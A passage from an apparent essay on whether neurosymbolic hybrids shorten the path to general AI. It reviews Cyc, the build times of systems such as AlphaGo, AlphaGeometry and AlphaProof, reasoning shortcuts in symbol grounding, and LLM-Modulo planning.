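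A more interesting project with the same clinic resembled a hybrid. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each correlation, starting with a mutation's effect on a protein and leading through about ten steps to a disease such as early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else that researchers could check in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. The account comes from Cyc's founder and includes no success rate, but it shows how explicit rules can make a statistical guess testable.

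The larger prediction failed. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. Davis wrote in 2016 that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that this view was common even among specialists in knowledge representation. He added that very few outside researchers had used Cyc, though its customers had kept paying for thirty years.

Outsiders can't easily tell why Cyc fell short. Davis thought that nearly all of its assertions were probably true, but nobody outside knew what share of common sense they covered, and Cycorp had published very few examples of what the system could work out. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had a lukewarm reception because it was closed. The experience of one secretive company is weak evidence that common sense can never be put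 into rules, but it is much better evidence that people can't enter those rules by hand quickly enough to fit a forecast that general AI will arrive soon.

### The reasoner that Cyc switched off

Cyc also had trouble with reasoning. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they don't all share one mother. A logic with variables and words such as "every" and "there exists" can express the difference. Many large databases can't, because their designers chose a simpler language that a computer can search quickly. Google's Knowledge Graph holds more than 500 billion facts, far more than Cyc, but facts about particular people and places are different from general rules.

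Cyc's staff chose the richer language and then spent years looking for one fast method of reasoning in it. Lenat and Marcus conclude that such a method probably doesn't exist. The staff instead wrote specialised reasoners, twenty by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One stores in advance which places lie inside which others, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another applies the quadratic formula. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff showed experts its chain of reasoning, asked how they avoided such cumbersome reasoning themselves, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

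Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. The team eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, so they switched it off about a decade before the 2023 paper. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

A laboratory that wants to give an LLM general common-sense reasoning will therefore find excellent engines for particular kinds of problem, but no ready-made general one. It will need some way to choose between the specialized engines.

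### Rules that hold most of the time

Belle and Marcus name two obstacles to a purely logical AI that apply well beyond Cyc. Almost every application lacks some of the relevant knowledge, and few rules about the world are true without exception. Cyc treats most of its rules as true by default, and when two arguments conflict, it generally prefers the more specific one. For example, teachers usually sit down for much of the day, but gym teachers don't, unless they have a broken leg.

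Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Fred, who lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc should conclude that Fred speaks Basque. The example is hypothetical, but most people in the real Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so a system that held this rule would reach the wrong answer even though its reasoning was valid.

Even when the logic is reliable, a long argument can also be unreliable if its premises are rules of thumb, because small doubts accumulate. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If every step relied on a separate rule that held 99% of the time, and the exceptions were independent, the whole argument would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Many steps in a real argument are safer than that, since arithmetic, for example, has no exceptions.

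Other rules fail because the setting changes. Standing up and cheering shows approval at a football match but not in a lecture. Cyc files each assertion under a context, so it can represent that there are Jedi in Star Wars but none in Texas. In 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts. Someone still has to write the rules for which conclusions carry over from one context to another.

Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the journal Nature that "Cyc was trying to turn common sense into math," which she thinks was almost surely a bad idea. She would use symbols only where they help. Lenat and Marcus want to keep the logic and have LLMs supply what Cyc lacks. They admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that it handles ordinary language less well than chatbots do. In their plan, an LLM would propose new rules in Cyc's language,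 and Cyc would test whether it could already prove or disprove them.

If LLMs can translate English into logic accurately enough, this would remove most of the typing, but the rules would still need checking, which Cycorp's staff did by hand for every rule. At one minute per rule, checking 70 million proposed rules by hand would take about 650 person-years. The plan therefore saves decades only if software can also do most of the checking, but Cyc can't disprove a false rule about a subject that its knowledge base doesn't cover.

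### The software industry as a counterexample

Software engineers have good reason to object to the claim that rules are so hard to supply. They write exact rules for a living, and banks, airlines and tax offices run on millions of lines of them.

Ordinary software works largely because people have made its tasks exact first. A payroll program can calculate the right salary because a contract and the tax law define it. When cases are less uniform, the organisation makes them fit. For example, an online form rejects an address without a postcode, and a clerk deals with the customer who doesn't have one. Lenat and his colleagues wrote in 1985 that working from a detailed specification had been of little use in AI because the field deals with ill-structured problems.

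The objection has become stronger since then, because engineers no longer have to write all the rules. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs for games it had never seen, without a specification. But wrong rules soon became obvious in each game, because the next move didn't have the predicted effect. A manager who promotes the wrong person may not find out for years, and may never learn what rule would have prevented the mistake. In work like management, easier programming produces many more candidate rules without showing which are right.

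A symbolic component can be useful in work that it only partly covers. A program can check that the dates in a legal argument are consistent, or that a budget adds up, even if no program can judge whether the argument is fair or the budget wise. Much human intellectual work, including most programming, accounting and mathematics, has exact rules, either throughout or for long stretches.

The symbolic algorithms are available, but their usefulness where nobody can state exact rules is unproven. A forecaster has no reason to add years for inventing interpreters, solvers, planners or proof checkers. However, Cyc's history counts against any plan that depends on people writing down the rules for common sense. The components already exist if general AI needs symbols only for the parts of its work that have exact rules, but a large part of the hybrid is still missing if it needs a complete rulebook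 for common sense.

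## Measuring how long earlier combinations took to build

Most of the symbolic parts already exist, so a forecaster needs to know how long it takes to join them to neural networks. Developers have done this several times, and their papers give the dates.

The intervals below run from the first public demonstration of a combination to the first version that performed at expert level or reached mass use. They exclude earlier private work, which can add a year or more.

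The time is far longer when counted from the invention of the symbolic method. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could search through chess moves, and AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player 65 years later. AlphaProof came 68 years after the Logic Theorist, and ChatGPT began using Python about 63 years after the first Lisp interpreter. These intervals are similar because the symbolic methods all date from the early years of computing, and the networks all became good enough to combine with them only within the past dozen years.

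### AlphaGo

Before 2014, the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, they played many quick games from it to the end, called rollouts, choosing moves partly at random, and counted how often each side won. They then ran more rollouts on the moves that had done well so far. They played like strong amateurs.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, December 2014) described a 12-layer network trained on 27.4 million positions from human games. It predicted the expert's next move 55% of the time, and the expert's move was among its top ten choices 94% of the time. The researchers wrote that joining it to a tree search was "far from trivial" because the network was too slow, assessing about 850 positions a second while the search played about 47,000 rollouts. They therefore let the search continue while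 new positions waited in a queue for the network, and added its predictions when they arrived. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

AlphaGo has a policy network that suggests moves, as the 2014 network did, and adds a value network that estimates who will win from a given position. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the value network at first memorised the games in its training data, because successive positions differ by only one stone. The team solved this by having AlphaGo's networks play each other and training the value network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game.

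To choose a move, AlphaGo repeats four steps many times:

1. It follows a path through the possible continuations. At each position on the path, it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of that move so far, and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it.
2. When the path reaches a new position, the policy network assigns a probability to every legal move there.
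3. AlphaGo scores the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.
4. It uses the score to update the average of every move on the path.

It then plays the move it has tried most often. The bonus makes the search try the policy network's suggestions early, but it shrinks each time a suggestion is tried, so the search soon stops trying bad ones.

AlphaGo's developers could not have predicted everything about the combined system from its parts. They trained one policy network on human games and made a stronger version by having it also practise against itself. The stronger version won more than 80% of the games between them, but AlphaGo played better when the weaker one guided its search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a wider variety of promising moves.

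In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, by five games to none. Silver and colleagues write that people had thought this was at least a decade away. The win came ten months after the first demonstration, and five months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The speed problem was not fully solved, as the version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

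Facebook built a similar program, darkforest, at about the same time. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports that adding tree search made darkforest as strong as the best other programs, though it was still weaker than AlphaGo. So a second company could connect the parts quickly, but reaching professional strength required better networks, more computing power or both.

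### Language models that call tools

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. GPT-3 received a question and the text of the current page, and replied with one of a few commands, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. It had not learned the format of these commands, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second network to predict these preferences. The best version wrote 64 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

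WebGPT's developers put their effort into combining an existing search engine with an existing language model. But modern search engines contain neural networks, so a Python interpreter is a better test of how long it takes to add a symbolic component.

In *PAL* (November 2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues connected an LLM to a Python interpreter without any further training. They showed the LLM a few worked examples solved by short programs. For a question about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, the program sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, and adds them. Python runs it and returns 11. They describe writing such examples as "easy and quick", and accuracy rose on every arithmetic test they tried. The LLM still has to write the right program, since, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter will also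 run a wrong one.

In PAL, the researchers decided in advance that every question would go to Python. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide for itself when to call a tool. They wrote only a handful of examples for each tool, and had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text. One such text says that 400 out of 1400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Just before "29%", the model inserts a call to a calculator, which divides 400 by 1400 and returns 0.29. The researchers then measured whether this result made the following words easier to predict. They kept the call only if

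L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. Finally, they trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in. According to Schick and colleagues, earlier methods had needed large amounts of human labelling or had worked only for particular tasks, and this had held back wider use.

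In July 2023, 19 months after WebGPT and eight months after PAL, OpenAI opened Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT write and run Python, to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. But mass use is an easier standard than expert performance, and Belle and Marcus write that LLMs with such tools did not seem to understand reliably how to use them. A stricter finishing date is April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which it had trained by trial and error to call tools while reasoning. Measured from WebGPT to o3, tool use took three years and four months.

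### AlphaGeometry

Proofs in olympiad geometry often need a point or line that the question doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can mark the midpoint of the third side, join it to the opposite corner and compare the two halves. Routine rules then complete the proof. A symbolic engine can apply such rules quickly and without mistakes, but it has no good way to choose which of the endless possible points to add.

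AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, uses a language model to make that choice. The symbolic engine first derives everything it can from the given facts. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model suggests a construction, such as the midpoint, and the engine adds it to the facts and tries again. They repeat this until the engine finds a proof or time runs out.

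The developers said the main obstacle was a shortage of training data, because people have written very few geometry proofs in a form that a machine can check. To generate more, they had a program draw random diagrams and the symbolic engine derive whatever followed from them. The program then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that didn't appear in the theorem, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an extra construction. Marcus notes that he and Lenat had proposed something similar in 2023, using a symbolic system as a source of truth for a language model.

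AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems within the contest's time limit, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. The best earlier program had solved 10. AlphaGeometry already performed at this level when DeepMind first showed it to the public, so counting from that date would give an interval of zero. A fairer start is May 2021, when researchers published Inter-GPS, which answered school geometry questions by having a network predict which theorems a symbolic solver should apply. That was two years and eight months before AlphaGeometry's release. Even this interval may be too short, since AlphaGeometry's lead developer, Trieu Trinh, had worked on the problem for about four years.

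AlphaGeometry is also a narrow system. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that it coordinates its two parts well, but in a limited context.

### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

Proof checkers have the same difficulty with missing steps. Metamath, one of the simplest, accepts a proof that 3 + 2 = 5 if the proof shows that 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and that 4 + 1 = 5. It can check both statements easily, but nothing in the original goal suggests writing 4 + 1. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) saw producing original terms like this as a major weakness of automated provers, and thought a language model could supply them.

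Their system, GPT-f, starts from the statement to be proved and works backward. The language model proposes 32 next steps, and the verifier rejects the invalid ones. Each valid step replaces the goal with smaller ones, and GPT-f next works on the goal whose chain of steps the model rates most probable. The proof is complete when no goals are left. GPT-f proved 56% of the theorems in a test set, compared with 21% for the best earlier system, and the maintainers of the main Metamath library accepted some of its new, shorter proofs.

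Polu and Sutskever wrote their own Metamath verifier in Python because exchanging messages with an outside one would have been slow and brittle. They could do this because a Metamath verifier needs only a few hundred lines of code. They chose Metamath over Lean partly because it was easier to connect to a neural network.

*FIMO* (2023) describes several of the steps that followed. In expert iteration, a model trains on the proofs it has found so that it can find harder ones. Another method, called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, turns an ordinary written proof into a formal outline with gaps for an automated prover to fill.

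AlphaProof combines a language model, a tree search similar to AlphaGo's, and the Lean proof checker. The model proposes steps in Lean, the search selects which to pursue, and Lean checks them. AlphaProof then trains on the proofs it finds. DeepMind gave it about 80 million practice problems, which another language model had produced by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them.

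In July 2024, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people translated them into Lean. It took up to three days per problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

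### The intervals side by side

| Combination | Start | Finish | Interval | Kind of hybrid | Hard step, according to its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | December 2014: deep network joined to tree search | October 2015: beats Fan Hui | 10 months | A network guides a symbolic search | Running slow networks inside a fast search |
| LLM tool use | December 2021: WebGPT | July 2023: Code Interpreter | 1 year 7 months (3 years 4 months to o3) | An LLM calls a tool | Teaching a model when and how to call tools without much human labelling |
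| AlphaGeometry | May 2021: Inter-GPS | January 2024: near gold-medal level | 2 years 8 months | A network suggests constructions to a symbolic engine | Too few machine-readable proofs to learn from |
| Theorem proving | September 2020: GPT-f | July 2024: AlphaProof helps reach silver-medal level | 3 years 10 months | A network guides a search, and a verifier rejects bad steps | Producing original mathematical terms |

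Most of the hard steps concern the network's speed, its training data or the quality of its suggestions. None of the developers had to invent a new kind of symbolic reasoning first, but they did have to adapt symbolic parts, as Polu and Sutskever did with their verifier.

The starting date can change these figures a great deal. Maddison and colleagues mention NeuroGo, a program that combined a small neural network with a conventional search in 1996. Counting from that program would lengthen the Go interval from ten months to 19 years. Polu and Sutskever cite Holophrasm, a network-based prover for Metamath from 2016, which would double the interval for theorem proving to eight years. Also in 2016, a group that included Google researchers trained a network to write short Lisp programs for an interpreter to run, almost seven years before Code Interpreter.

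The later dates are better for estimating how long integration takes, because the early networks were far too weak. The networks that earlier researchers applied to Go usually had a single, fairly small hidden layer. In tests by Maddison and colleagues, a small three-layer network won 3% of its games against a standard program, and a 12-layer network won 97%. The delay after NeuroGo was therefore mainly due to the lack of better networks, and those years should be counted in the forecast for everything else that general AI requires. But it is easier to see in hindsight that the networks had become good enough. If today's are still too weak for the hybrid that general AI needs, a demonstration this year could be followed by a long wait for better networks, as NeuroGo was.

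### Combinations that stalled

The table has another bias, because it includes only combinations that worked. Several others attracted attention but never reached expert level or mass use.

DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) gave a neural network a separate memory, in which it learned to store and look up information. In this deep hybrid, the memory worked somewhat like a computer's, but every operation on it was gradual, so back-propagation could train the whole system. After training on random networks of points, it could plan routes on the London Underground. But it was slow to train and hard to scale up. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. It could look back over its whole input and was much easier to scale up. Researchers published improvements to DeepMind's design for a few years, but no major system grew out of it.

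The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (2019), by Jiayuan Mao and colleagues, answered questions about pictures of simple objects. One network found the objects, another turned the question into a small program, and a symbolic procedure ran the program on the objects. To answer whether the rubber object is behind the green one, the program would find both and compare their positions. Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this kind of task, while hers needs a tenth as many. The original system worked on tidy artificial scenes and used operations its designers had chosen. Mao has since used similar methods to guide robots that wash dishes or make tea. Other researchers kept the programs but had an LLM write them, and general-purpose models that take in images directly now answer most such questions.

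DeepProbLog (2018), which connects neural networks to a logic that can handle probabilities, is still mainly a research tool. It can learn to read handwritten digits when the training labels give only the sum of each pair, but its exact calculations require a lot of computation as problems grow.

OpenAI's robot hand, another hybrid, solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* reports Marcus's objection that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out the solution. The neural network moved the fingers, which was the hard part. The hand succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts on the hardest scrambles, and OpenAI had closed its robotics team by mid-2021.

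By a rough calculation, including the four stalled combinations makes the expected build time much longer. The four successful ones took about two years on average. If the stalled ones are counted as still unfinished today, all eight have had a combined total of about 42 years in which to succeed, or one success for every 10.6 years. If the chance of success were the same every year, half of all such combinations would be finished after about seven years.

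Neither figure is a good forecast by itself. The eight cases are a small, hand-picked sample, and including more obscure failures would lengthen the estimate. But a task can still be solved after a particular design for it is abandoned. Computers can now answer questions about pictures very well, though seldom with Mao's original system. The assumption of a constant yearly chance also fits the record badly, because every success came within four years and none of the stalled designs has succeeded later. The record looks more like a mixture of combinations that work fairly soon and combinations that other methods overtake.

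### Where the record applies

In Go, geometry and formal proof, the rules are exact and a program can tell whether an attempt has succeeded, so a system can practise at large scale without people judging each attempt. AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million positions whose outcomes a program could determine, about 1,400 times the number of human judgements that WebGPT's developers collected. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof also had tens of millions of problems to practise on. For work of this kind, the record supports the view that integration takes years rather than decades.

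There is little evidence about work that can't be checked automatically. The best example is WebGPT, because people had to judge its answers. It shows that human judgement can replace an automatic check when each answer takes minutes to assess. None of the successful cases involved work like running a department, where a decision may take years to prove right or wrong. These cases don't show that a hybrid for such work would take decades, but they also give no reason to expect one within four years.

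It is also better evidence about shallow and middling hybrids than about deep ones. In all four successes, the network and the symbolic part stayed separate and exchanged moves, proof steps or text. The Differentiable Neural Computer, which came closest to putting symbol-like operations inside a network, was one of the failures. If Marcus is right that general AI needs much closer integration, the short intervals in the table may not apply.

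### Whether hostility caused the delay

Marcus gives Code Interpreter as an example of neurosymbolic AI in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He blames Hinton's hostility to symbols for years of delay.

Code Interpreter needs an LLM that can write working programs, and OpenAI's Codex, the model used in PAL, first appeared in the summer of 2021. Hostility could therefore have delayed Code Interpreter by at most about two years, unless more money for symbolic research would also have produced a model like Codex sooner. Some deep learning researchers close to Hinton also worked on hybrids, including his former student Ilya Sutskever, a prominent champion of deep learning who co-wrote the 2014 Go paper, the AlphaGo paper and the GPT-f paper.

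Even if Marcus is right that the delay was longer, its cause has since weakened, because OpenAI has sold a hybrid since 2023 and has trained models specifically to use symbolic tools since at least 2025. So even on his account, the long wait for Code Interpreter isn't evidence that the next hybrid will take equally long. A forecaster who expects another long delay needs evidence that the remaining integration is difficult even for a laboratory that wants it and can pay for it.

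## Testing the reply that translating between networks and symbols is the hard part

In Go, geometry and formal proof, the computer receives the problem already in symbols. A Go board is a grid of black and white stones, and people translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean before AlphaProof started on them. Most human work starts from something messier, such as a photograph, a conversation or a vague request. Someone has to put the situation into the right symbols before a solver is useful, and state what counts as correct before a verifier is. A sceptic can therefore accept that solvers and proof checkers are ready and still expect general AI to take a long time.

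Both difficulties can arise with the exam timetable. Suppose the school has only a box of handwritten sign-up forms instead of a list of clashes. If a network misreads "biology" as "geology" on some of them, the solver will produce a timetable that perfectly fits the wrong sign-ups. The solver also can't allow for a head teacher's unwritten wish to keep the two hardest exams apart, just as it can't detect a clash that the school forgot to list.

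### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of connecting symbols to things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells his best-known illustration, a Chinese dictionary with all its definitions in Chinese. A person who knows no Chinese can keep looking up words but will find only more Chinese words. Harnad thought symbolic programs were in the same position. Cyc could hold the rule that horses have heads, but nothing in it connected the symbol for a horse to any actual horse.

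Harnad's solution was itself a hybrid. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, it starts with telling sensory inputs apart and picking out the features that mark a category, which neural networks can learn to do. The names of these categories form a basic set of symbols, which the system can combine to build the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes this indirect grounding through words from direct grounding through the senses and movement.

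The grounding problem is therefore mainly an argument against symbols without networks. Philosophers disagree about whether an LLM, which learns largely from text, means anything by its words, but a forecaster can leave that dispute aside. A solver can give useful answers as long as its symbols match the right things, whether or not the machine understands them. Whether training produces that match matters more to a forecast.

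### Right answers from wrong symbols

Developers often train a hybrid on final answers alone, because labelling every object in every picture is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small example to show how this can go wrong.

A hybrid receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. A neural network reads them as two bits, a and b. A symbolic part then computes a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data contain the correct value of a XOR b but not the bits. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

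| Bits in the images | Bits the network reads | Correct answer | Hybrid's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every reading is wrong, but every answer is right. XOR depends only on whether the bits differ, and reversing both of them doesn't change that:

(1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b

More training data of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every possible case. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

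If the network reads each image separately and in the same way, it has four options: read both digits correctly, read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, call everything 0, or call everything 1. The last two always give the answer 0, which is wrong when the digits differ, so training rules them out. That leaves the correct reading and one shortcut, the swapped reading, and nothing in the training favours the correct one.

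A network that looks at both images together can get the right answer in more ways. It can read 0, 0 as either 0, 0 or 1, 1, since both give the answer 0, and it can read 1, 1 in the same two ways. It can also read 0, 1 and 1, 0 in two ways each. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to read the four pairs that always give the right answer, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

Addition is safer. Let r(a) be the number that the network reads when it sees the digit a. If the training data include pairs of identical digits, the correct sum for such a pair is 2a, so

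r(a) + r(a) = 2a, and therefore r(a) = a.

If every digit appears in such a pair, the network must read all of them correctly to get every sum right. This proof assumes that the network reads each image separately and in the same way, and it fails if the right pairs are missing. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would remove the ambiguity. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. The second then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

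Designers can check small tasks for shortcuts before they train anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino built a program that does this (*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, 2026). In one example, a network must learn to recognize the digits 0 to 3 from two facts: 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do 1 and 2. Eight ways of matching the images to the digits fit those facts, even if no two images may stand for the same digit. The researchers also proved that checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large task.

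### What a wrong symbol costs

A hybrid with a shortcut can work well until someone uses its symbols for another purpose. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a driving system with the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its network can label pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision in every training example. Marconato and colleagues then imagine the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. Because the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road.

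This matters for general AI, which must constantly use old concepts in new situations. Marconato and colleagues say that the research literature contains many cases of shortcuts in standard tests, but that it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications.

The damage is severe in some of those tests. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduced a set of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks for studying the problem. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) ran DeepProbLog on several of these tasks and measured how well it identified the individual concepts, using the F1 score, which falls when a system misses a concept or reports one that isn't there. DeepProbLog scored 4% on an addition task with many pairs of digits missing from the training data, and 25% on a task with rules about coloured shapes.

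Andolfi and Giunchiglia then gave the system one labelled example of each concept and had it judge new images by their similarity to those examples. The scores rose to 96% and 94%. For the ten digits, this takes only ten labelled images. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that how designers connect the rules to the network also has a large influence.

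These remedies are less reliable on realistic images. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither labelled examples of this kind nor more extensive labelling removed every shortcut on a driving benchmark. They also describe a way to find the concepts that most need labelling. A developer trains five to ten networks on the same answers, using a method that favours different interpretations of the images. The networks will tend to agree on concepts that the answers determine and differ on the rest, so people can focus on labelling the rest.

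The experiments are weaker evidence about today's largest models. A network trained only on final answers has no labels showing what a pedestrian is, but a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, has already been trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to prevent some shortcuts. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) describe an approach in which a developer prompts a pretrained model for the symbols and passes them to a program, with no further training. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026) replaces perception modules that work in only one domain with a vision-language model, and gets better results than asking the model for the answer directly.

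Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models also misidentify some basic visual concepts, and that they sometimes invent symbols that don't fit the input but still lead to the right answer. The XOR proof shows why we shouldn't infer correct symbols from correct answers. But it gives little reason to expect a delay of decades, since a few labels can often fix the problem and pretraining already supplies many.

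### From networks back to rules

Some designs also need translation in the other direction, from what a network has learned to explicit rules. D'Avila Garcez wants a system to learn a little, extract rules from the network, reason with them, train the network on the results, and repeat. He calls extraction the main bottleneck. He thinks it may be impossible for a whole LLM because of its size, so he suggests extracting rules from small parts of a network during training.

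A hybrid in which an LLM writes a program or a proof avoids the extraction step, because the LLM's output is already in symbols. The difficulty of extraction would therefore delay general AI only if these shallower hybrids are not enough.

### Who writes the verifier

Even a system with the right symbols needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argue that LLMs can't reliably make or check plans, but are good at suggesting them. Their LLM-Modulo framework applies the propose-and-reject arrangement to plans. Outside programs, called critics, report faults to the LLM, which tries again until all the critics accept its plan or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

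The method worked well on simple planning problems that already had a verifier. An LLM solved 82% of problems about restacking blocks within 15 rounds, and 70% of problems about delivering packages. But when the researchers disguised the blocks problems by renaming the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%. The verifier was as reliable as before, but the LLM rarely suggested correct plans.

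*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) tests the method on travel planning, with a limit of ten rounds. A plan has to meet common-sense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the traveller's own requirements, such as a budget. With critics for the common-sense constraints only, GPT-3.5 Turbo always delivered a plan. Its plans met 67.9% of those constraints, but only 16.7% of the plans met all of them, and 2.8% also met the traveller's requirements. Compared with using no critics, the full set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from zero to about 5% and made GPT-4 Turbo 4.6 times as successful.

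Those LLMs are obsolete, so their low scores are a poor guide to how a current one would do. It matters more that the researchers made the critics from the benchmark's own scoring rules, so the LLM received feedback on exactly the points that would later decide its score. Real travellers have no such set of rules, and may discover only when they see the plan that they don't want to change trains at midnight.

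Kambhampati and colleagues propose using LLMs to help users complete vague requests and help experts describe how a domain works. This could save a lot of labour, but someone still has to confirm that the result is what the user wanted. Better LLMs will suggest better plans and probably better critics, but a critic can't enforce a requirement that the user hasn't thought of and the LLM hasn't suggested.

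### A robot solves the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the translation a hybrid can learn for itself. A simulated robot arm played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one place to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The arm used numbered blocks instead of discs.

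They compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the hybrid, one network locates the blocks, a symbolic planner works out the sequence of moves, and small networks carry them out. They further trained π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of which showed complete solutions with three blocks. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, and none showed a complete solution. They also tested a second version of π0 that received a correct plan one instruction at a time.

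| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks, not in the training data | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training, in megajoules | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt, in kilojoules | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid used about one-eightieth as much energy as π0 in training and a tenth as much in each three-block attempt. The training figures leave out the energy that π0's developers had already spent on creating it, and including that energy would make the gap larger.

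Most of the gap between the systems on the three-block puzzle comes from how reliably each one picks up a block and puts it down. The puzzle takes seven moves to solve. If every move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, π0 alone would solve it in 38% of attempts (0.87^7), π0 with a plan in 3% and the hybrid in 93%. The measured rates were 34%, 0% and 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements rather than a wrong order of moves. This explanation is simpler than the one Marcus gives in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which presents the study as evidence that hybrids generalise better because a symbolic planner does the planning.

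The four-block puzzle requires a different first move, and here the hybrid's plan clearly helped. The top block has to go to the middle platform first, but π0 carried it to the right, as in the three-block version. It did this even when it received the correct instruction in a form that had appeared in its training. Integration can therefore also fail after the planner has produced a correct plan, if the network can't turn the plan's words into the right movement.

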